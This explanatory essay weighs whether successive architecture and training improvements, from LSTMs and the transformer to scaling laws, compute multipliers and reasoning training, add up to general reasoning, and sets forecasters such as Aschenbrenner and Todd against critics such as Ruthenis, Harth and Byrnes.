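# Do Successive Improvements to AI Models, Such as the Transformer, Add Up to General Reasoning?

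## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Since the early 2010s, researchers have repeatedly changed how they design and train language models, and the models have become far more capable. Some forecasters conclude that further changes of this sort will produce general reasoning, the ability to solve problems in many domains that take several dependent steps and have no close examples in the training data. Critics reply that most of the changes made models cheaper or more fluent without improving their reasoning, and that only rare new ideas improve it.

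The forecasters hold what may be called the cumulative view, and their critics the breakthrough view. Spelled out, the cumulative view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers have improved architectures and training methods again and again.
2. These improvements made models more capable.
3. Reasoning is among the capabilities that they raised.
4. The series of improvements will continue.

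So we should expect AI to reach general reasoning.

Hardly anyone rejects the first premise as it stands. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) lists a series of innovations: the transformer (the 2017 design on which most language models now rest), better ways of encoding word order, and faster ways of carrying out the same computation. People disagree about how the gains are distributed among such innovations. A forecaster can treat progress as a trend if many modest changes produced the gains, but if two or three changes produced nearly all of them, there is hardly a trend to extrapolate. That would also weaken the fourth premise, because the date of the next leap can't be predicted from a history of rare ones.

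The second premise is fairly safe if "capable" means good at predicting text, as it has in most measurements of progress. The two views disagree mainly about the third premise. Evidence on that premise comes from experiments that vary a model's design and then test its reasoning, and from the scores of successive models on reasoning tests.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Gains can continue forever and still add up to a limited total, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 1. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that the gains have no limit below general reasoning. Theoretical work on what a transformer can compute bears on that assumption.

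### How a language model learns

A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random values, run real text through the model, and after each batch shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. Nobody needs to label the data, since the text itself supplies the right answers. This long first stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

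Developers can change the network's architecture, its training data and its training recipe. The architecture determines which operations the network applies to its input, and in what order. The training recipe covers the remaining choices, such as the rule for updating the parameters and the size of each update.

Pretraining loss, the score that training reduces, is the average penalty per word. The penalty for each word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. It is 1.39 if that probability was 1/4 and 0.69 if it was 1/2. Small differences in loss matter more than they seem to. Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that a fall in loss multiplies the probability of a whole text by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's length. A fall of 0.1 makes a 100-word passage about 22,000 times more probable.

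Hanada argues that learning to predict words teaches a model other skills because those skills improve its predictions. For example, web pages often contain a French phrase followed by its English translation, and a model that can translate will predict the English better. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 8 million web documents, learned to translate a little in this way without being trained specifically to do so. The cumulative view depends on reasoning being learned in the same way. But the loss is an average over every word, and predicting most words in ordinary prose takes no chain of inference, so the loss can fall a good deal even if reasoning doesn't improve.

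### How an LSTM reads and how a transformer differs

Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it, a list of numbers that goes by the name of the hidden state. In the simplest version the new summary at step t is

hₜ = σ(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·eₜ + b)

where eₜ is the list of numbers that stands for the current word, W, U and b are parameters, and σ squashes the result into a limited range. The influence of an early word has to pass through one such step for every later word, and repeated multiplication usually shrinks it towards nothing. Hanada puts the useful memory of a simple recurrent network at around ten steps.

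The LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a recurrent network with a repair for this. It carries a second list of numbers, the cell state c, and updates it with gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each word:

cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·c̃ₜ

The forget gate f sets how much of each old entry survives. The input gate i sets how much of the new candidate information c̃ comes in, and an output gate sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. If an entry's forget gate stays at 0.99, about 61% of the entry remains after fifty words, compared with about 0.5% at 0.9. A well-trained LSTM can hold information this way for several hundred steps.

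Two weaknesses remain. The cell state has a fixed number of entries, so a long document has to fit into the same space as a short one. The network also cannot begin step t before it has finished step t−1, so extra processors do little to speed up work on any single text.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence altogether. Earlier networks had used attention, a mechanism that lets one position in a text draw directly on another, as an aid to a recurrent network. The transformer relies on attention alone to move information between positions. For each word it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of words by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, entry by entry, and adding up the products. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the word's output is the weighted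 sum of the values. In matrix form:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)·V

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Dividing the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key vector, keeps them from growing too large.

Hanada has an invented example about the discovery of the structure of DNA. Suppose a sentence names Watson, Wilkins and Franklin, and then Crick. The query for "Crick" meets the four keys, with these results (Hanada's scores, already scaled):

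| Word | Score | e to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crick | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.32 |
| Watson | 0.7 | 2.01 | 0.29 |
| Wilkins | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.19 |
| Franklin | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.19 |

Suppose one entry in the values represents the topic of sexism in science, and that it is 1 for Rosalind Franklin, who many people think deserved a share of the Nobel Prize, and 0 for the three men. The output for "Crick" then has 0.19 in that entry. Without Franklin in the sentence, the entry would be 0. The other names in the sentence can therefore change the meaning represented for "Crick" in one step, however far apart the names are.

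A transformer repeats this many times. Each layer has several attention heads, which are separate sets of queries, keys and values, so one head can represent "Franklin" as a chemist and another as the face on a banknote. After attention, a small ordinary neural network processes each position separately. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the transformer adds numbers that encode each word's position. A model that writes text also needs a mask, which stops each position from using later words, so that the model can't copy the answers during training.

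The practical benefit was faster training, because a transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once. It still has to generate text one word at a time. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that a recurrent layer needs as many consecutive operations as the text has words, whereas an attention layer needs a constant number. However, attention compares every word with every other, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. On English-to-German translation, their smaller model beat the best earlier system with about a twenty-third of the training compute (the arithmetic operations spent on training). Vaswani and colleagues were aiming for better translations and shorter training, not reasoning.

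### What "improvement" can mean

Loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute increases. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve, relating loss to compute, model size and the amount of data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of each quantity. The exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by only about 5%. With an exponent of 0.050 for compute, halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. They also found that a transformer's shape had little effect on loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. Later versions of the law, including the one that Ho and colleagues build on, add a minimum called the irreducible loss, because no model can predict text perfectly.

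The curve can be used to quantify an improvement. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call this measure the compute-equivalent gain. It is the compute the old method would need to match the performance of a model trained with the improvement, divided by the compute actually used to train that model. If the improvement halves the compute needed for a given result, the gain is 2.

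The table below gives made-up figures for the loss above the floor. With the old method, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this excess by 0.8.

| Training compute | Old method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Method A always matches what the old method would reach with ten times the compute, so its gain is 10 at every scale. Method B is a scale-dependent improvement, with a steeper curve. At a compute of 1 it does no better than the old method, at 10 its gain is 10, and at 100 it matches what the old method would reach at 10,000, a gain of 100. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the change from LSTMs to transformers behaved like Method B, and that the refinements made to the transformer after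 2017, taken together, behaved much more like Method A, with a far smaller gain.

This picture separates three things that people mean by "improvement". The first is the same result for less compute. Read across, the table for Method A shows that an excess of 1.28 now takes 10 units instead of 100. The second is a better result for the same compute. Read down from the budget, the table shows that 100 units now give an excess of 1.02 instead of 1.28. The first two are the same change seen from two sides, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains in a newsletter with very similar curves. Critics who dismiss an improvement as "only" efficiency tend to overlook that a developer who saves compute can always use it for a stronger model.

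A breakthrough is a change that gives a new kind of reasoning ability, one that no affordable amount of extra compute would have given the earlier method. The clearest example would be a new method that reached an excess of 0.82 when the old method's curve went flat at 1.00. No budget would bring the old method to 0.82, so the new method's gain would have no finite value, an edge case that Gundlach and colleagues note in their definition of gain.

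The word "affordable" makes the boundary in that definition depend on budgets. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a 100-fold gain is worth a little over three years of growth in compute, which most people would call a head start. A million-fold gain is worth nearly ten years, so for anyone planning within a decade it may as well be a new ability. A scale-dependent improvement can therefore begin as a saving in compute and become, at large enough scale, the practical equivalent of a breakthrough.

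The size of a compute-equivalent gain depends on what one measures. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not make a model as useful overall as five times the compute would, since many enhancements are narrow, like learning to use a calculator. Their most striking example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained further on human demonstrations and preferences. They estimate its gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found none on many standard language tests. A large gain measured in pretraining loss therefore does not establish the third premise; establishing it requires measuring reasoning.

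### Why general reasoning is hard to test

That is a problem because there is no agreed test for general reasoning. The definition involves both careful step-by-step thought and unfamiliar problems, and each is hard to test.

It is hard to be sure that a problem is new to a model trained on a large part of everything people have written. One remedy is to disguise a known problem. In Block world, a classic planning puzzle, the solver rearranges stacks of coloured blocks. Researchers have tested models on versions with the ordinary words replaced, so that remembered examples would be of little use. But the disguise itself can make the puzzle harder. In some versions one object could "feast" another, which conflicts with what a language model has learned about English. In others the words were random strings that would have confused most people too.

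The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken have argued that a model reasoning step by step, with a 5% chance of error at each step, will usually fail a task of fifteen steps. Its chance of getting every step right is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46%. A low score on long problems may therefore mean that a model cannot reason, or that it can reason but makes occasional mistakes. These two explanations lead to opposite forecasts, because occasional mistakes are the kind of problem that small improvements can gradually reduce.

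Human ability doesn't provide a clear standard for general reasoning. Seven-dimensional noughts and crosses has simple rules, but almost nobody can play it in their head. General reasoning comes in degrees, so whether a model "has" it depends on where the tester sets the threshold.

### How the question became a forecasting dispute

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he extended past trends and called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That same month, François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered $500,000 in prizes for beating ARC, a set of visual puzzles Chollet had created. Chollet believed that language models match new problems against a vast store of old ones, and that no amount of scaling would let them handle real novelty.

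*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a LessWrong post by eggsyntax, contrasts the two positions. If language models cannot reason generally, and neither scale nor added tools will soon fix that, then dangerous AI is at least one significant breakthrough away and short timelines become less likely. If there is no fundamental obstacle, Aschenbrenner's extrapolation looks much stronger. The evidence against the models was their poor performance on block world, ARC and scheduling problems. A commenter almost immediately discredited the scheduling evidence by finding errors in the test, including a meeting that required a journey whose duration the problem never gave. Eggsyntax gave a 65% chance, "with high uncertainty", that the existing architecture, with tools, would improve enough to do original AI research.

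Some readers doubted that a missing breakthrough must mean a long wait. One commenter expected language models to automate the search for better architectures and find a successor to the transformer. Another thought a missing breakthrough mainly made the timing less certain, since whoever found it might get powerful systems out of smaller models, and sooner than the trend lines implied.

Four months later, in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), eggsyntax raised the estimate for original AI research from 65% to 80% in response to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. On plain block world, o1-preview scored 97.8%, up from the previous best of 57.6%. On the disguised version, it scored 52.8%, up from 4.3%. The ARC results were weaker evidence for the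 new method. o1-preview scored 21.2%, compared with 9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model, had also scored 21%.

The disguised block world result is hard to explain as memorization, and it seriously weakened the claim that language models could not reason at all on novel problems. It helps much less in deciding between the cumulative and breakthrough views. The underlying network was still a familiar kind of language model, which fits the cumulative view that this was one more step in a series. But the improvement came from a new training method and far more computation when answering, and the score rose from almost nothing to more than half in one release, which looks much like what the breakthrough view predicts.

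In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, an introduction to the whole series of posts, eggsyntax later wrote that he considered the question settled. He saw no fundamental architectural obstacle, and gave an 85% chance that language models would contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they would match most people at most cognitive tasks. Both figures are conditional on progress continuing as expected, without a shortage of data or compute, so they already assume the fourth premise.

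## The case that improvements add up to general reasoning

Proponents of the cumulative view measure each improvement by how much compute it saves, then calculate the combined saving. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), where he calls the compute-equivalent gain a "compute multiplier". He writes that every leading company frequently finds small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally a very large one of about 10×.

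Amodei gives the sizes but not the numbers of each, so the mix below is invented.

| Gains | Combined factor | Share of total growth, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of 1.2× | 6.2 | 33% |
| Two of 2× | 4 | 25% |
| One of 10× | 10 | 42% |
| All thirteen | 248 | 100% |

A 1.2× gain saves only a sixth of the training budget, but ten such gains account for a third of the growth here, while the one major discovery accounts for less than half.

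The total of 248 assumes that the gains are independent, so that each keeps its full value when combined with the others. If the two 2× gains removed the same waste, together they would give only 2×, and the total would drop to 124. Amodei largely assumes independence, and only experiments that combine improvements can show how far it holds. He guesses that the yearly total is about 4×, compared with the 1.68× his team estimated in 2020. The newer figure, however, seems to include better hardware, which the older one left out. At 4× a year, a developer would reach 248× in four years.

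### From cheaper training to stronger models

Efficiency gains make models more capable because developers spend the savings on further training. Amodei imagines a model that costs $1 million to train and solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40%, and a $100 million model that solves 60%. A 2× efficiency multiplier would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million, but a company with $10 million would still spend it all and get a better model. On his curve, each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, so a 248× multiplier would raise the score from 20% to about 68% for the same $1 million. Forecasters call the product of raw compute and all the multipliers "effective compute". On the loss curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, 248 times the effective compute would cut the loss by about 24%.

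Amodei uses the same reasoning to explain away an apparent leap. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released V3, a model that came close to American models at a much lower training cost. He estimated that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older. If costs fall by about 4× a year and V3 was also about 2× behind the American models on the scaling curve, a training cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been normal. He called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

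But Amodei puts reasoning training under the heading "shifting the paradigm", which covers the rare occasions when developers add a new kind of scaling to the training process, rather than counting it as a multiplier. He also calls the scaling curve "a crude average that ignores a lot of details". So even a correct total of 248× would measure how much further a model had moved along the curve, and we would still need a reason to think that reasoning lies along the same curve.

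### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner adds up gains from compute and algorithms by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that raw compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that better algorithms added one or two more. He compares OpenAI's models at the start of those four years to a preschooler and at the end to a smart high-schooler. He expected about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, two of them from algorithms, and so another jump of about the same size.

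Architecture plays a modest part in this forecast. The algorithmic gains he lists include mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token, and several small changes to the transformer and its training recipe that were together worth about 6× at small scale. Another gain, of 3× or more, came simply from a better balance between model size and data. He allows that someone might find another breakthrough like the transformer, but he estimates in a footnote that it would be worth only about 10×, and his best guess does not depend on it.

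Aschenbrenner attributes reasoning mainly to what he calls "unhobbling". He thinks a base model has learned far more than it shows, and that fairly modest changes bring out the rest. Letting a model write out a chain of thought, for example, could improve its results on maths and reasoning problems as much as a compute increase of more than 10×. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates models, GPT-4 scored 5% as a base model and 20% with the further training it had at release. Better training and tools later raised its score to nearly 40%.

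He also suggested that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might teach models to plan and to correct their own errors. He estimated that if models could then think for 10,000 times longer, the effect might equal a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute, though he took that ratio from experiments on the board game Hex. Three months later OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained in much this way. This successful forecast is probably the best evidence for his version of the argument.

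Aschenbrenner's argument depends on his belief that the "raw intelligence is (mostly) there" before "unhobbling", his term for releasing abilities a model already has. He illustrates this belief more than he argues for it. If reasoning training creates an ability instead of releasing one, the gain comes from a new method, and a trend in base models would not have predicted it.

### Todd's drivers, and why small gains might matter for reasoning

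Benjamin Todd's case depends even less on architecture. He published it in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026 as *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He names four drivers of progress: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning that teaches reasoning, more thinking time per question, and scaffolding, the software that gives a model memory and tools for long tasks. Architecture contributes only as one source of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which multiplies a fourfold yearly growth in compute.

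Todd expects new drivers of progress to keep appearing, because researchers look for another method when one approaches diminishing returns. He counts a new driver every one or two years, and something as fundamental as the transformer about once a decade. His argument doesn't depend on any particular method continuing to work, but it relies on a rate drawn from a handful of cases, and it is easy to divide a period into "drivers" in hindsight. Todd himself expects growth in compute and the research workforce to slow from around 2030, unless AI can take over much of the research by then.

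He says less about whether the gains might run out before AI reaches general reasoning. He points out that people learn messy jobs with a few decades of practice, so AI should in principle be able to do the same. The human example shows that some learning system can do this, but not whether this series of improvements will lead to one.

Todd does have a real argument, though, about the link between ability and reasoning. Because errors compound, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish only 12% of twenty-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82%. A series of unremarkable improvements, each removing a few errors, could therefore look from outside as if a new ability had suddenly appeared.

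The same arithmetic may explain why reasoning training failed at first. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct chain of thought only if the model sometimes produces one, and Todd writes that before 2023 the individual steps were too unreliable. On the twenty-step task, with sixteen attempts at each problem, a model with 70% reliability per step would produce at least one correct chain on about 1% of problems, leaving almost nothing to reward. At 90% reliability, it would do so on 87%. Ordinary improvements to a base model can thus make it reliable enough for a new method to start working. Consistent with this, Amodei observes that several companies could produce reasoning models soon after OpenAI as long as they started from a strong pretrained model.

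A chess experiment provides some support. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models of a given size solved more puzzles the more pretraining they had. The stronger models kept their lead after fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning, and so gave reinforcement learning a better start. The experiment varied the amount of pretraining in one narrow domain, so it supports the idea of a threshold but doesn't show that better architectures help a model reach it.

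### Smooth progress from separate inventions

Many people doubt that successive improvements to AI models follow a trend toward general reasoning, because new architectures are separate inventions and inventions come in jumps. No series of refinements to the candle would have produced the light bulb. Training can improve a network's parameters in tiny steps, but nobody can get from one architecture to another that way.

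The reply is that even if each invention is a jump, many jumps can add up to a fairly smooth line. Suppose improvements arrive at random and average 4× a year. If each were a 10× gain, there would be about six in a decade, and more than half of all years would bring none. If each were a 1.2× gain, there would be seven or eight a year. Nearly three years in four would bring between five and ten, for a yearly gain of between 2.5× and 6.2×, and only about one year in two thousand would bring none. So progress can be predictable even if no single invention is, provided that the sources of improvement are numerous, independent and individually small. The last condition matters a good deal, because one 10× gain has the same effect as nearly thirteen 1.2× gains.

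In *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (2026), the programmer Malte Skarupke writes that the code of a current open model still looks much like the transformer of 2017, but almost every detail has changed. One model family went from handling about 8,000 tokens at a time to 128,000, mostly because its developers better understood how to stretch its encoding of word order. Some models now store numbers in a format with only fifteen possible values. New optimizers are half the reason that entrants in a contest to train a small model have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Training data is better filtered, and explicit "sinks" let attention ignore everything when nothing in the text is relevant. Skarupke used to believe that language models needed algorithmic breakthroughs to get over their strange mistakes, but he no longer does.

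Skarupke's list is good evidence that there are many sources of improvement, but weaker evidence about reasoning. Much of the list concerns memory and speed, and he infers that the rest "adds up" from the overall pace of progress, without measuring how much each item contributes. He also describes rivals to the transformer that are improving in the same piecemeal way. If one of them overtakes it, the jump in performance could be small, because the new architecture would take the lead when it was only slightly better.

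Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, agrees that the work is piecemeal. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he describes how developers now improve a model at a particular task by gathering and cleaning data for one programming language or one area of medicine, or by building simulated environments where the model can practise using a web browser. He expects this work, together with the limited generalization that models achieve, to sustain rapid progress even without a breakthrough, but he rejects the idea that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence in just a few years.

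Ng's account poses a problem for the cumulative view. When developers build a practice environment for each task, they give the model close examples that a general reasoner isn't supposed to need. A thousand such additions would make a model very useful, but they would make it a general reasoner only if skills carried over from one domain to the next, and Ng thinks models transfer skills far less well than people do.

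### The record of failed predictions

Another argument is inductive. Language models have repeatedly passed limits that skeptics predicted for them. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within months GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this fairly consistently, as Todd recounts, and GPT-4 did so easily. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exam before 2029. GPT-4 got an A about two months later.

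Forecasters sympathetic to this view have also underestimated progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. GPT-6 Astra scored near the maximum on a harder set of FrontierMath problems in September 2026.

These cases are a reason to doubt predictions that AI will never do something. They are weaker evidence that small improvements are enough, as Aschenbrenner's favourite example illustrates. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) introduced MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and reported that the best models solved about 5% of them. It argued that relying on bigger budgets and bigger models would be impractical, and that progress would probably need new algorithms. Within about a year the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%.

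The forecasts of slow progress were badly wrong, but the researchers were partly right that progress would need new algorithms. According to Aschenbrenner's own notes, the model that reached 50% took a majority vote among 64 attempts at each problem, and training after pretraining later raised GPT-4's score from about 50% to 72%. New methods arrived sooner and more cheaply than most people expected. There is also a selection problem, because people who collect failed predictions have little reason to collect accurate ones.

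### From lower loss to better reasoning

The weakest assumption is that two models with the same loss reason equally well, however they reached it. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner calls it a misconception that scaling works only for loss, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's performance on coding problems followed a steady trend over a millionfold range of compute. Todd, also in a note, proposes to skip loss and relate compute directly to benchmark scores. Both describe what happens when developers add compute, but neither shows that a better design has the same effect as adding the compute it saves.

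*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to testing the assumption. It compares models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data. When it plots the models' ability against their loss, they all fall on a single curve, with no visible difference due to how they reached that loss. But the tests it scored by accuracy mostly cover reading comprehension and common sense. On school mathematics and programming, the smaller models did hardly better than chance, so the study instead measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct answer. That measure is itself a kind of loss, so it is not very surprising that a model's loss predicts it.

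The relation between pretraining loss and reasoning is looser when researchers score chains of thought. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, and then fine-tuned the models on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to reason better afterwards. But in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss reasoned worse, and the setting that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best reasoner. A change to the training recipe can therefore lower loss but worsen reasoning, at least in models with around a billion parameters, the size of those in the groups with exceptions.

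Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a similar limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He adds that loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

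Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers evidence for the cumulative view that does not depend on loss. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same point on it. That is faster than Amodei's guess. But the estimate attributes to "software" all progress that extra compute does not explain, including new architectures, cleaner data and the invention of reasoning training. It therefore cannot distinguish a steady accumulation of small gains from one large step.

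## The case that most improvements leave reasoning unchanged

People who hold the breakthrough view can accept nearly every efficiency figure that forecasters cite, but they doubt that those figures track reasoning. They also disagree about what language models lack. Some blame the training objective, while others blame a missing component, the way models learn, or the whole class of model. A discovery that satisfied one of these critics might not satisfy the others.

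### Better prediction as the wrong goal

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, accepts scaling laws but not what people infer from them. He argues in *A Bear Case* (2025) that the laws "measure perplexity", which is different from general intelligence. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If Ruthenis is right, improvements could keep lowering perplexity for years without making models much smarter.

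Ruthenis pictures the problems a model can solve as scattered points, each a problem whose solution is in the training data, along with the problems very close to them. This would explain why a model can excel at one task and fail at a very similar one, even when any person who could do the first could do both. More training adds points, which makes the model useful more often, but it doesn't help the model cross the gaps between them. He thinks people overlook these gaps because they do part of the work themselves. Someone who brainstorms with a chatbot picks out the sensible suggestions and credits the chatbot with good judgement.

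He went further in the comments on the post, writing that this kind of AI had reached most of its potential for general reasoning by GPT-3.5. That claim is hard to reconcile with o1-preview's large improvement on the disguised version of block world.

He predicted that each new GPT, at least up to GPT-6, would be a smaller improvement than the last. Reasoning training would not carry over meaningfully to subjects where answers are hard to check. Language models would end up as only useful tools, and someone would find a different approach in roughly 5 to 15 years. A model that reasoned well in subjects where answers can't be scored automatically would prove him wrong. He also made an exception for mathematics, saying that if AI solved it, his other predictions might fail too. AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made that exception more relevant.

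Ruthenis also tried to explain why inventions should come in jumps. A reader had suggested that small tweaks might add up to general intelligence, as small changes did in human evolution. He answered that small changes add up this way only in a continuous search. All the designs must be variations on one common material, and it must be possible to get from any design to any other through intermediate designs that are all useful. DNA provides this common material for organisms, and a network's parameters provide it for the programs the network can run. He argued that technology has no such material. His example from AI was the step from fully connected networks, where every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, to transformers.

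That example leaves out the intermediate steps. Recurrent networks and LSTMs preceded the transformer, and researchers had added attention to translation systems three years before it. Ruthenis later withdrew the claim that no continuous path joins one technology to another. He kept the narrower claim that the next leading technology usually develops separately from the current one, just as the car did not come from improving the horse.

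The narrower claim is plausible, but it weakens the cumulative view much less. Another reader pointed out that cars around 1910 were only a little better than horses. Someone who had extended the trend in travel speeds would not have been far wrong, even without knowing that engines were coming. Ruthenis replied that he meant continuity in designs, not in performance. That is a fair distinction, but a forecast of AI's abilities is a forecast of performance. He also allows that the missing approach could be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". If so, it may be impossible to tell in advance which tweak will be the missing approach.

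### Generating thoughts and judging them

In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025), Rafael Harth divides human thinking into an unconscious process that produces ideas and a conscious one that assesses them. He thinks language models can produce ideas but lack a dedicated component for assessing them, so they resemble a clever, well-read person who says whatever comes to mind. He expects this to hurt them most in sequential reasoning, where each step depends on the one before.

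He tests this with a puzzle. Seven numbered cards lie in a circle. Four consecutive cards each have two neighbours with matching numbers. The other three each have two neighbours with different numbers. What could the seven numbers be?

The obvious guess is to make nearly all the cards the same. But with six 0s and one other number, the odd card also sits between two 0s, so five cards have matching neighbours instead of four. It helps to number the cards and suppose that cards 2 to 5 are the four in question:

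- Card 2 needs cards 1 and 3 to match, and card 4 needs cards 3 and 5 to match, so cards 1, 3 and 5 share a number, a.
- Card 3 needs cards 2 and 4 to match, and card 5 needs cards 4 and 6 to match, so cards 2, 4 and 6 share a number, b.
- Card 7 has some number x. Card 1 lies between x and b, card 6 between a and x, and card 7 between b and a. These pairs must all differ.

So a, b and x can be any three different numbers, for example 0-1-0-1-0-1-2.

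None of these steps is hard, but hardly anyone could see the answer at once. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed immediately and got it wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning and occasionally got the right answer. By early 2025, an ordinary model from DeepSeek was checking its work and starting again. It found the key idea several times but still gave a wrong answer, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved the puzzle. Harth therefore accepts that a generator that reads its own output can reason in sequence, but he doubts that it can do so for very long.

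Harth also divides sequential reasoning into three types, each contained in the one before. Type A is sequential reasoning of any kind, including the card puzzle. Type B is the part of A where nobody can easily check whether a step is right, as when a scientist decides which line of research to pursue. Type C is the part of B where someone derives a new concept to think with. People need new concepts for long projects because a concept packs many steps into one. He observes that GPT-4o could prove a theorem about abelian groups in a few lines because mathematicians had already done nearly all the work when they developed concepts such as Pontryagin duality.

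Harth said the models of early 2025 could manage about four consecutive steps, though he admits he made the number up. In the comments he predicted that they would gain steps at a steady rate rather than keep doubling their number. Starting from four, a model that gained one step a month would need 83 years to reach a thousand, while one that doubled every year would need eight. Sustained doubling in the length of problems that models can solve would therefore be strong evidence against his view. He also described a private test of ten logic puzzles, of which models had so far solved first one, then two, then three. If they solved all ten within a year, he would think it more likely than not that language models could scale to AGI (artificial general intelligence).

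The weak point in Harth's argument is the idea that judging requires its own machinery. He calls his description vague and its foundation shaky, and says a proper defence would take more than 20,000 words. His critics think one network can propose ideas and then judge them. Google's AI co-scientist, for instance, had an existing language model propose research hypotheses and then weed out the poor ones, without any new training. If careful prompting can supply much of the judgment Harth finds missing, ordinary engineering can address the gap. Weeding out bad hypotheses is still some way from inventing a concept, though, and two other critics base their whole case on the difficulty of inventing concepts.

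### Learning that stops when training stops

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks language models are the wrong kind of learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that they lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for the whole brain fit into a small genome. Yet people with this one design took up farming, science and rocketry, which their ancestors on the savannah didn't need, and a person can learn a new field such as industrial design without any change to it.

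Byrnes predicts that language models will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, whatever developers add to them. He expects a brain-like successor to do such things after training on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. He guesses that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years. Hardly any researcher expects a leap that large. If he's right, the record of efficiency gains in language models is almost no help in predicting when AI will reach general reasoning.

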